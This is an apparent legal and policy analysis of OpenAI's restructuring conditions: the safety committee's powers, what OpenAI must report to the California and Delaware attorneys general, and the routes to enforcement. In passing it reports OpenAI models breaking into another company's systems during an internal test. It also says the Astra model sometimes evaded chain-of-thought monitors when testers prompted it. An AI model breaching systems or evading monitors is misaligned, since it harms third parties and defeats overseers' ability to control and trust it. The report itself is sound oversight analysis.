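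If OpenAI Group refused, the Foundation could ask a court to enforce the contract and block the release. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace the company's directors "at any time", so it could also appoint new ones who would obey. As a stockholder, it could claim that the directors had broken the mission-only rule.

The committee probably could not take any of these steps alone. The Foundation's full board would have to take them, and most of its members also sit on the board that had refused. If the Foundation's board did nothing, the attorneys general could step in, though perhaps not before the model was on sale. OpenAI could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that would not undo harm already done.

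This overlap also makes the company unlikely to openly refuse an order from the committee. Most of the committee's members attend the company's board meetings and would normally settle a disagreement long before anyone issued an order. The committee is more likely to fail by asking for too little.

### Where does "safety and security" end?

No public document defines what counts as a safety and security matter, although both the approval right and the mission-only rule depend on it. Testing for biological weapons risk clearly counts and subscription pricing does not, but many decisions fall in between. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Breaking up the Preparedness team is also hard to classify, because it changed the company's safety practices but was also an ordinary staffing decision.

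OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing the relevant part of the contract. California should already have a copy because paragraph 9 requires one, which puts Bonta's office in a much better position than the public to judge what the committee can do.

The most important uncertainty is how the committee's power applies to models that OpenAI has not released. A model can do damage before it goes on sale, while the company is training it, testing it or letting employees use it. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, when there was no release for the committee to halt.

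The memorandum can be read as letting the committee stop only a model's release, or its training as well. Paragraph 9 refers to "model development and deployment", and development must include training. But the paragraph has the committee oversee "processes and practices", which need not mean approving each training run. Paragraph 11 allows mitigations "up to and including" halting a release. If that is the most drastic step available, the committee cannot stop training, but if it is only an example of a drastic step, the committee can also require that a dangerous training run be stopped. The wider reading, which nobody has tested in public, makes better sense because the safeguards a model needs while it is being built may come too late if the committee can act only at release.

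OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm before release, during internal development, even if nobody was trying to misuse it. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and did not restart one large run until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), many research projects involving OpenAI's next model, Astra, stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. The company also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees may use it.

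These are exactly the kinds of mitigation that a committee with power over development could order. OpenAI presented them as the company's own decisions.

Early involvement also matters because some models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. If the committee first learned of such a problem at the final review, it would have to accept it or make the company discard months of expensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

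### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The committee's members are part-time directors with other careers. Kolter heads a university department, and D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer website Quora. They oversee a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain calls it unrealistic to expect them to do so without full-time staff and expert advisers.

Paragraph 13 offers a way to get that help by requiring a Support and Services Agreement. Under the agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the company's advanced research, intellectual property and AI models. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

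These terms are generous, but the Foundation has to use them. Paragraph 13 does not mention the committee or set a minimum number of staff. OpenAI Group has some grounds for resisting a request, because both sides must act reasonably and access to research must preserve the value of the intellectual property. Anyone OpenAI Group lent to the committee would also be checking their own employer's work. The Foundation could avoid that problem by hiring independent experts with its own money, but Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff by September 2026.

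OpenAI's chair, Taylor, does not seem to regard safety as the Foundation's work. In testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than it appears to. Still, it leaves out the Foundation's direct say over safety, which it kept in no other area of the business.

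Kolter has better access to information than an ordinary outside director of a charity. Under paragraph 10, he may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and anything else it sends them about AI safety and security. He cannot vote at those meetings, including on the budget for safety research or the choice of chief executive.

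Kolter's access also depends on what the company tells its board. If managers do not report a problem to the directors, paragraph 10 does not entitle him to hear about it. He would have to rely on the committee's own briefings or its power to ask questions.

### Kolter's testimony

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model. He also said the company had not pushed back.

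The questions may be better evidence of the committee's power than the two formal requests. If a request for data can delay a release, the company must be waiting for the committee to finish its review before releasing the model. In practice, that is close to a right of approval, and it may be what paragraph 9 means by "effective".

In the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not identify the models or explain what worried the committee. The timing of the delays is also unclear. The committee has had the power to delay releases since September 2024, so one or both of the formal requests could predate the attorneys general's conditions.

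Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with paragraph 11 based on this testimony. That is fair for delays, but paragraph 11 gives the committee the power to require action, and Kolter spoke only of requests. The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee's authority, or equally because the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. Although he was under oath, Kolter was also describing his own work, as a director of an organisation on trial.

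### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra gave the committee an obvious occasion to use its authority. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI said in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

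Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. Someone therefore had to judge whether the new protections were good enough without a standard agreed in advance. The committee's power to look beyond the thresholds is most useful in this situation.

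Neither of OpenAI's two September statements about Astra mentions the committee. OpenAI wrote that "we" had delayed parts of the work and that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, without identifying who made the decision. Two years earlier, when it announced the committee's new powers, it had volunteered that the committee reviewed the safety tests for its o1 model. The committee may well have reviewed Astra too, and could have caused some of the delay, but OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had done either.

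Later that month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to concerns among the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

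## What must OpenAI tell the attorneys general?

OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it changes who controls the company, publish a yearly report, and meet regularly with their offices. But no condition expressly requires it to tell them when one of its models breaks into someone else's computers. How much the two offices learn from the meetings depends mostly on what they ask, and nearly all the information comes from OpenAI.

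The table sets out the terms of the California Attorney General's memorandum. The last column gives the number of the matching paragraph in the Delaware statement, as cited in Not For Private Gain.

| What OpenAI provides (California paragraph) | When | Required content | Recipient | Delaware paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's report (17) | At least once a year | Progress toward the mission | The public | 15 |
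| Meeting with members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee (18) | Twice a year | Operations and progress toward the mission | Attorney general | 16 |
| Meeting with senior members of OpenAI Group (18) | Every quarter, and more often as needed | Operations and progress toward the mission | Attorney general | 16 |
| Contract giving the Safety and Security Committee its approval right (9) | Promptly, and again after any material amendment | The contract or amendment | Attorney general | 7 |
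| Notice of a material change to that committee's authority (11) | In advance, with no set period | Not specified | Attorney general | 9 |
| 21-day notice (19) | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | All material facts | Attorney general | 17, which omits headquarters moves |

The Delaware Department of Justice's public summary is much vaguer. It leaves out the reports and meetings, and mentions only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance". That phrase sounds broader than the actual list of events that require 21 days' notice. For example, the list doesn't include replacing Kolter as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which most people would call a significant change in governance.

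### Reports and meetings

Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to report to the public, so the annual report gives outsiders information that most such companies do not provide. But paragraph 17 requires only that the reports "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, which encourages OpenAI Group to list its successes. The company does not have to describe its failures, cover any particular subject or have an outsider check its figures.

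In September 2026, Not For Private Gain proposed eight subjects for the first report, though OpenAI could ignore them all and still argue that it had complied. The subjects included how the Safety and Security Committee had used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents, and how directors handled their duties to two boards. The group also wanted figures for the committee's staff and funding, so that readers could compare them from year to year.

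Because the reports must be "fully public", OpenAI will leave out anything that could help an attacker or a competitor, and paragraph 17 does not provide for a confidential version for the attorneys general. The reports are due "at least annually", which most naturally means the first is due by late October 2026, but OpenAI might argue that a report on its first full calendar year could wait until 2027. None had appeared by September 2026.

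The meetings are potentially more useful because the attorneys general can ask questions. If the Foundation's directors and OpenAI Group's staff attend separately, each office can hold at least six meetings a year. But OpenAI only has to make people available, so it would still comply if an office never asked to meet. Not For Private Gain expected the meetings to lead the attorneys general to use their ability to actively oversee OpenAI, which was optimistic because the conditions don't require either office to hold a meeting. By September 2026, the group knew of no public information about how often the meetings took place or what was discussed.

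The people who attend may not be those who know the most about safety. Paragraph 18 names the Mission and Strategy Committee, not the Safety and Security Committee, so Kolter does not have to attend. The "senior members" of OpenAI Group could be its lawyers rather than the people who test its models. An attorney general can ask for a particular person but has no stated right to choose who attends.

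Before the meetings, OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda and ensure that the office has "timely information about its operations". This is the broadest duty in the memorandum, because a company's operations include how it tests and secures its models. It is less clear whether the duty applies between meetings. Suppose OpenAI's staff met Bonta's office on 1 July and a model escaped from a test the next day. OpenAI could wait until about October to mention the escape if it only has to prepare the office for each meeting, but that would not be timely if the duty also applies between meetings.

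The wording supports the narrower reading, because the sentence is about what OpenAI does "in advance of those meetings". An attorney general could ask for an extra meeting, but would first have to hear about the incident from someone else.

### The 21-day notice

OpenAI's duties to report on the Safety and Security Committee's powers are fairly weak. OpenAI can send California the committee's contract after signing it, and although it must give advance notice of a change to the committee's authority, one day's notice might be enough. An amendment that narrowed the committee's approval right would require both advance notice and a copy afterward, but one that only changed how managers brief the committee might require just the copy.

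The 21-day notice is stricter. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission in its certificate of incorporation;
- an amendment to the certificate that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

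The list is narrower than the Foundation's six vetoes, and narrower than "any restriction of the nonprofit's governance rights", which is how Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* describes it. With the Foundation's approval, OpenAI Group could rewrite its governance guidelines without giving either state 21 days' notice. It could also sell a large part of its business this way, as long as the sale was not a change of control, a term the memorandum does not define.

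The 21-day notice requirement may also not cover removal of the mission-only rule. It applies only to changes to the mission, and OpenAI Group could delete the rule without changing the mission's wording, although the Foundation could veto the deletion. California would have other grounds for complaint, because paragraph 8 describes the rule as part of the certificate, and removing it might count as a material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. Neither ground would guarantee the attorney general 21 days' notice.

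The 21 days begin when the attorney general's office receives a complete notice. Under paragraph 20, a notice that arrives after 5 pm, or on a weekend or holiday, counts as filed on the next business day. For example, a notice that arrives at 6 pm on Friday 5 March 2027 counts as filed on Monday 8 March, so the Foundation can consent on Monday 29 March at the earliest. If it arrived at 4 pm, the earliest date would be Friday 26 March.

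An incomplete notice does not count as filed. Suppose the notice of 5 March announced a merger but left out a side agreement about board seats. If the office asked for the agreement on 22 March and received it on 25 March, the 21 days would start that day, and the Foundation would have to wait until 15 April. If OpenAI never sent the agreement, the 21 days would never start.

This could give the attorney general more than 21 days. The memorandum does not specify who decides whether a notice is complete. The San Francisco Superior Court would settle a dispute, and by the time it ruled, the office might well have had its three weeks. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to disclose everything upfront, especially if investors have set a deadline. An attorney general who kept requesting more documents would probably lose in that court eventually.

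Notice of a sale of the company should also arrive while the terms can still change, because Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's approval before OpenAI Group signs a definitive agreement, not just before it completes the sale.

### Experts and "the determination"

Three weeks is a short time to judge a complicated transaction; Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year. Paragraph 20 partly solves this by letting California's attorney general keep experts of his choice under contract, so they are ready when a notice arrives. The Foundation reimburses his office's reasonable direct costs. Paragraph 18 of the Delaware statement also covers experts.

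The Foundation pays only for help in reviewing transactions that require a 21-day notice. If Bonta's office hired a computer scientist to study the Hugging Face incident, it could not bill the Foundation under paragraph 20. In a year without notices, the office might also have to pay a retainer itself, because the reimbursement covers the cost of conducting a review. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that had required a notice, so neither state had an obvious occasion to use its expert clause.

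Paragraph 20 also covers the attorney general's costs in "making the determination", but doesn't specify what he determines. The phrase probably doesn't mean that he has to approve the transaction, because paragraph 19 requires only notice to him. The drafters could have required his approval explicitly, as they did in paragraph 7, which requires the Foundation's "prior written approval" for certain acts.

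The wording probably comes from California's law on sales of nonprofit health facilities, which has a very similar clause on reimbursing the attorney general. Under that law, the attorney general determines whether to consent to the sale. The drafters of the memorandum seem to have adapted the reimbursement clause without including that power. Paragraph 20 also mentions "notices or requests", although paragraph 19 does not require OpenAI to request anything.

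The most workable reading is that the attorney general decides whether to object. If he objects, he can ask a court to block the transaction before the Foundation consents. If he does nothing, the Foundation can go ahead after 21 days, but his silence is not approval, and he could still sue later, when the transaction would be much harder to undo.

### The planned stock-market listing

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public is the most likely reason for it to send a notice. OpenAI Group filed for an initial public offering on 8 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). Investors valued the company at about $852 billion at the time. OpenAI called the timing "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and said filing gave it the option of listing sooner (Fortune, 2026).

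OpenAI had aimed to go public in the second half of 2026. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that it was leaning toward 2027 because of volatile technology shares and SpaceX's weak performance after listing. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. The June filing was confidential, so the public could not learn from it what would happen to the Class N stock.

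Listing the shares would not by itself require a 21-day notice, but other changes OpenAI makes in order to list might. The table applies paragraphs 7 and 19 to the most likely steps.

| Step | Foundation's written approval? | 21-day notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No | No |
| Selling new Class B common stock to the public | Possibly | No |
| Giving public stockholders a vote in electing directors | Yes | Yes |
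| Rewriting the governance guidelines to suit a stock exchange | Yes | No |
| Setting a date for the Class N rights to end | Yes | Yes |
| The Foundation selling its ordinary shares | The Foundation decides for itself | No |

The doubt about Class B stock comes from an exception in paragraph 7. The Foundation's veto over new voting stock does not cover Class B shares that OpenAI Group issues in an acquisition or similar deal. The drafters would not have needed this exception unless they thought Class B shares might otherwise need approval, and it does not mention public offerings. Even if the Foundation had to approve the sale, it would not have to notify the attorneys general as long as its Class N rights stayed the same. Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to publish any approval of the listing.

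A stock market listing could also weaken the Foundation without OpenAI having to notify the attorneys general. When the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, removing a director it supported required the votes of about 90 percent of the other shares. Not For Private Gain calculates that the March 2026 funding round may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3 percent. If new shares then made up a tenth of the listed company, the Foundation would hold about 20 percent, and removing a director it supported would require about 83 percent of the other shares.

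Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board. But without its ordinary shares, the Foundation could no longer help outvote investors who wanted to remove a cautious director. Those investors could then dismiss up to a third of the board each year, though the Foundation would choose the replacements. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has asked the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure.

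A listing could strengthen oversight in other ways. Stockholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2 percent of its shares to sue directors for neglecting its public purpose. At a valuation of $852 billion, those shares would be worth about $17 billion. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Many more people could therefore sue OpenAI Group's directors, although most of them would have bought their shares to make money. SEC rules also require companies to publish certain important contracts when they list, which might make the Safety and Security Committee's approval contract public.

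The California memorandum has no special terms for a listing and would stay in force after one. The Foundation would still have to give notice of a later change of control or mission, and the meetings would continue.

### What OpenAI does not have to provide

Neither the California memorandum nor the published accounts of Delaware's terms specifically require OpenAI to give the attorneys general:

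- reports of safety incidents;
- minutes of the Safety and Security Committee's meetings, or its reasons for approving a model;
- the results of safety tests;
- access to its models;
- interviews with its staff;
- an independent safety audit.

The omission of incident reports matters most, because an attorney general who doesn't know about an incident cannot ask about it. A California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The conditions do not require OpenAI to send Bonta those reports too, and Delaware has no role in that system.

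Without minutes or test results, the offices would struggle to judge whether the Safety and Security Committee had put the mission first. They could see that OpenAI had released a model, but not what the committee knew at the time or whether anyone had argued for a delay. Not For Private Gain warned them not to rely only on OpenAI's account of its compliance. The offices could check that account by interviewing staff, but the conditions do not set up a channel for worried researchers to contact either office. The memorandum also does not require anyone at OpenAI to certify each year that the company has kept its promises.

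An attorney general can still ask for any of this at a meeting. OpenAI might agree, since refusing would antagonise an official who can sue it. But the California memorandum gives the attorney general an explicit right to demand further information only when reviewing a 21-day notice. Otherwise he must rely on OpenAI's cooperation or use his general legal powers, such as an investigative subpoena.

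New York's attorney general, who is not a party to either document, subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation by 42 states. The subpoena covered records on advertising, health data, the treatment of children, deep-learning models and internal policies, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). The conditions do not specifically entitle California or Delaware to any of those records.

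## What can the attorneys general do if OpenAI breaks a condition?

Neither attorney general can fine OpenAI or order it to do anything without going to a judge. California can ask a court to enforce its contract with the Foundation, and both offices can use the powers over charities that they held long before the restructuring. Those powers cover more than the conditions do, but using them over product safety would be new, because charity cases are usually about misused money.

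### Suing on the memorandum

Under paragraph 24 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and both sides accept its jurisdiction. The memorandum sets no fine or automatic penalty and gives OpenAI no grace period to fix a breach, so Attorney General Bonta could sue on the day he learned of one. Ordinary contract law would determine what he could win.

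Damages would be of little use to California's attorney general. They compensate for a loss, and California would struggle to put a figure on the harm from, for example, a late annual report. The state's courts do not award punitive damages for breaking a contract. The memorandum also has no clause making the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

Specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires, would be much more useful. It suits OpenAI's more definite promises, such as publishing the report or keeping a second director off OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation were about to consent to a merger without giving 21 days' notice, a judge could forbid it to consent until the 21 days had passed. But California courts will not order specific performance of a term that is too vague for them to tell what it requires. OpenAI's promise to "continue" reducing risks to teenagers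 is that vague, so the most Bonta could expect is a declaration, a ruling on what the term means.

Any order under the contract would also have to be against the Foundation, since it is the only other party. A judge could order the Foundation to enforce its own agreements with OpenAI Group, but would probably hesitate to tell a charity whom to appoint to a company's board.

If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, Bonta would have to win a lawsuit to get a court order against it. OpenAI would risk contempt of court only if it then disobeyed that order. State attorneys general often settle with a company by filing a complaint and an agreed judgment together, which lets a judge punish the company for violating the terms. Bonta did not do this, so no judge has ordered OpenAI to obey the memorandum.

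Jennings has even less to enforce directly. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement of her decision mentions no court, penalty or remedy. She would have to bring a charity-law case and use the broken condition as evidence that the Foundation's directors were neglecting the mission.

### Could a court undo the restructuring?

California law allows a court to rescind an agreement obtained by fraud, so Bonta could ask for rescission of the memorandum if OpenAI misled his office. But rescission normally returns both sides to where they started, so OpenAI's promises would end along with his. He would do better to keep the memorandum in force, treat his promise not to object as having lapsed, and challenge the restructuring under charity law.

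Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, so he could bring a claim about the October 2025 restructuring as late as 2035. He may also have until 2029 to challenge the 2019 transfer of staff and research into the for-profit subsidiary. Bonta's promise does not cover that transfer, because paragraph 23 limits the memorandum to the 2025 transaction and preserves both sides' rights over any other transaction.

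Winning such a case would be difficult. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code applies to charities incorporated in the state. It lets a court cancel a contract only if:

- everyone who signed it is a party to the lawsuit;
- nobody who signed it gave value in good faith without knowing of the restriction on the charity's property;
- cancelling it would be fair.

The section may not govern a Delaware charity, but a judge would probably ask similar questions. OpenAI's investors could hardly claim they didn't know a charity was involved. They could more fairly argue that they invested after two attorneys general had announced that they would not object.

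Completely reversing the restructuring could also harm the cause the reversal was meant to serve. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that a ruling unwinding the restructuring would have put in doubt whether California could enforce its safety conditions. OpenAI Group's certificate contains the mission-only rule and creates the Class N stock, and neither would have much effect if the company ceased to exist. If a court found that OpenAI had misled the states, it would more likely keep the company intact and compensate the charity with money, extra shares or stronger control rights.

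### California's powers over charities

The Supervision Act gives California's attorney general investigative power that the memorandum does not. Section 12588 of the Government Code allows him to examine a charity's "transactions and relationships" to find out whether it is carrying out its purposes. He can order people inside or outside the charity to testify under oath and produce documents. Section 12589 gives his order the force of a subpoena, so a judge can compel anyone who ignores it to comply.

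For most charities, section 12588 is a power to inspect the accounts. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and how it tests dangerous models bears directly on that. The section could therefore cover incident reports, test results and committee minutes that OpenAI does not have to provide under the conditions. OpenAI might argue that those records belong to the business rather than the charity, but that seems weak because controlling the business is the main thing the charity does for its mission.

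The attorney general also has the subpoena power that section 11180 gives to the heads of all California state departments. He can use it to investigate matters within his office's jurisdiction, including consumer protection, without relying on OpenAI's status as a charity.

If California's attorney general finds a breach, section 12591 of the state's Government Code allows him to sue. He can ask a judge to stop directors from diverting charitable assets, or to make them return what the charity lost. Under section 12598, he can also recover reasonable legal fees and the cost of expert witnesses from the defendants, which matters because such a case would need computer scientists as well as lawyers.

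Removing directors would be a more drastic step. Section 5223 of the Corporations Code allows a court, at the attorney general's request, to remove a charity's director for fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and to bar that person from returning. But the legislature wrote the section for California corporations. OpenAI would argue that Delaware law governs the choice of a charity's directors because it is a core internal affair of the corporation.

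OpenAI can still make that argument. Paragraph 24 commits it to the San Francisco court only for disputes "arising under this MOU", so in a charity lawsuit it could raise the objections to California's authority that its lawyers set aside in May 2025. The memorandum's recitals name the Foundation as an organisation the Supervision Act covers, which makes it hard for OpenAI to deny that Bonta can investigate, but they do not settle which state's law defines the directors' duties.

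The precedents don't help the state much either. The groups that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 cited Lynch v. Spilman (1967), in which a nonprofit had allegedly transferred charitable assets to its own members for nothing, and a 1953 case in which another charity allegedly did the same while dissolving. They also cited a case about telemarketers who collected donations under false pretences. OpenAI's lawyers replied that these cases were nothing like OpenAI's situation. That objection has some merit, and it would be stronger in a case about safety, where the state would be challenging a decision to release a model and no money would have left the charity.

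Bonta can avoid these difficulties by using laws that apply to any business. California's unfair-competition statute lets him seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation, and its nuisance law lets him ask a court to end a danger to the public. He took this route when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations.

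### Delaware's powers

Jennings's authority over charities comes mainly from judges' decisions rather than a detailed statute like California's. She can sue a charity's directors in the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges hear disputes about corporations and trusts without a jury. The judges can block a transaction, reverse it or make directors repay a loss. Because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, it could not argue that the case belonged in another state. Jennings can also subpoena witnesses and documents under a law that lets her investigate matters of "public peace, safety and justice".

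Not For Private Gain says either attorney general could step in if the Foundation's directors appoint OpenAI Group board members who undermine the mission, or fail to remove them. It says either could also step in if the Safety and Security Committee, for commercial reasons, allows a dangerous release or accepts inadequate safeguards.

The hardest part to prove would be that the committee acted "for commercial reasons". If it had read the test results, asked questions and concluded in good faith that a model was safe enough, Jennings would probably lose, however much harm the model later caused, because Delaware law protects well-informed directors.

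The overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group improves Jennings's chances in court. In Weinberger v. UOP (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to each. A Foundation director who also sits on OpenAI Group's board could not use that second role to justify helping the company at the Foundation's expense. Jennings could ask the court to examine whether the decision was fair to the Foundation, instead of presuming that it was.

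The Court of Chancery can remove a director whom a court has already found disloyal, but the statute lets the corporation or its stockholders request this and does not mention the attorney general, so Jennings would have to ask the court to use its general power to protect charities. She might find it easier to get the directors to resign as part of a settlement.

The Delaware attorney general's most extreme power is to ask the Court of Chancery, under section 284 of the General Corporation Law, to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers. Courts treat this as a last resort for serious and persistent misconduct. Revoking the Foundation's charter would be self-defeating, because it would dissolve the charity that controls OpenAI Group. Revoking OpenAI Group's charter would close one of the most valuable companies in the world, and it is hard to imagine a judge doing that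 over a missed report or even a reckless release.

Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". A suit over the directors' duty of loyalty would be a far more credible threat than dissolution.

### Stockholders and the public benefit statute

OpenAI Group's status as a public benefit corporation adds little to the attorneys general's powers. The public benefit corporation statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the directors' duty to balance interests. Under Section 367 of the General Corporation Law, only stockholders above the ownership threshold can sue over that duty. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

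The Foundation, with more than a fifth of the shares, easily meets the threshold, as does Microsoft. An attorney general who thought OpenAI Group's directors were neglecting the mission could therefore urge the Foundation to sue them. If the Foundation refused for a bad reason, the attorney general could sue the Foundation's own directors over the refusal, but that would be a slow way to reach OpenAI Group's directors.

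A small stockholder might have a quicker way to enforce the mission-only rule. Section 367 sets an ownership threshold for suits about how directors balance interests, but the mission-only rule forbids OpenAI Group's directors to balance at all when they decide safety and security issues. A stockholder below the threshold could argue that it does not apply to a claim that the directors violated the certificate of incorporation. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI would reply that the claim was still a balancing suit.

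Individual directors of the Foundation might also be able to sue. In Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority. A director such as Kolter could rely on that case if he thought his colleagues had abandoned the mission, though OpenAI would again argue that Delaware law applied.

### Musk v. Altman

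As a donor, Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable obligations. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the charity's work into a business.

California's attorney general can appoint a private person as a relator, who sues on the public's behalf under the office's supervision. Musk first sought this role with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, but Bonta's office turned them down in a decision served on 14 April 2025. OpenAI's lawyers submitted the decision to the federal judge the next day in their *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Bonta's office also took the view that the Internal Revenue Service should determine whether OpenAI had violated its tax exemption,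 as OpenAI's lawyers later pointed out.

Musk's own claims went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours on 18 May to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. The jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, or whether Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival business.

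Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told reporters there had been "no finding on the breach of charitable trust claim" and that Musk's team planned to appeal, according to The Daily Beast. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

The verdict also left open whether a donor to a nonprofit AI laboratory can bring such a claim, as The Next Web points out. If the jury had reached the merits and found for Musk, wealthy donors might have become a third group of enforcers alongside the attorneys general and stockholders. For now, a donor who wants to challenge OpenAI would have to establish standing (the right to bring a case) before a court would consider OpenAI's conduct.

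The result of Musk's case does not prevent Bonta or Jennings from making a similar claim. Neither was a party to the case, and California's attorney general has ten years to sue, while Musk had three years.

### Why the public cannot sue on the memorandum

Bonta signed the memorandum on behalf of the people of California, but this does not allow individual Californians to enforce it. In California, someone who is not a party to a contract can sue to enforce it only if the parties intended to give them that right; benefiting from the contract is not enough. In Martinez v. Socoma Companies (1974), unemployed residents of East Los Angeles sued businesses that had promised the federal government they would hire and train people like them. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the promise.

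A similar suit against OpenAI would be easier to defend than that one. The residents of East Los Angeles were a defined group who had lost particular jobs, while the memorandum is meant to help everyone, and its paragraph 23 applies its terms "only to the Parties".

People harmed by OpenAI can still sue over their own losses, and other states can enforce their own laws. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and Altman under a state law against unfair trade practices, alleging that they put speed ahead of users' safety. Such cases don't depend on the conditions, and a win would not force OpenAI to honour them.

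Otherwise the public can only ask an attorney general to act. According to ArcaMax, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to Bonta's office about shares that Altman, D'Angelo, Brockman and Sutskever held in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI. The coalition called the holdings "evidence of self-dealing" and cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which restricts deals between a charity and its directors. If Bonta declined to pursue the complaint, the coalition would need his permission to bring it on the state's behalf.

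### One breach, followed through each route

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee ordered OpenAI Group to hold back a model that could help criminals break into hospital computers, and the company released it anyway. The table shows who could take the matter to court.

| Legal route | Who can sue | Defendant | What a judge could order | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California memorandum | California's attorney general | Foundation | Enforce the committee's approval right | The Foundation did not release the model |
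| California charity law | California's attorney general | Foundation and its directors | Protect the mission, repay losses | Which state's law governs the directors |
| Unfair competition or nuisance | California's attorney general | OpenAI Group | Stop the practice, pay penalties | Proving deception, illegality or danger to the public |
| Delaware charity law | Delaware's attorney general | Foundation's directors | Carry out their duties, repay losses | Proving disloyalty or bad faith |
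| Approval contract | Foundation | OpenAI Group | Withdraw the model | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| Mission-only rule | Foundation, perhaps other stockholders | OpenAI Group's directors | Reconsider using the mission alone | Directors can say the release served the mission |

The Foundation would argue that it kept its promise in the memorandum, because the committee had the approval right it was promised and OpenAI Group was the one that violated that right. Bonta would answer that paragraph 9 requires an "effective" right, and that a right the company can ignore without consequences is not effective. His answer seems the better one if the Foundation did nothing after the release.

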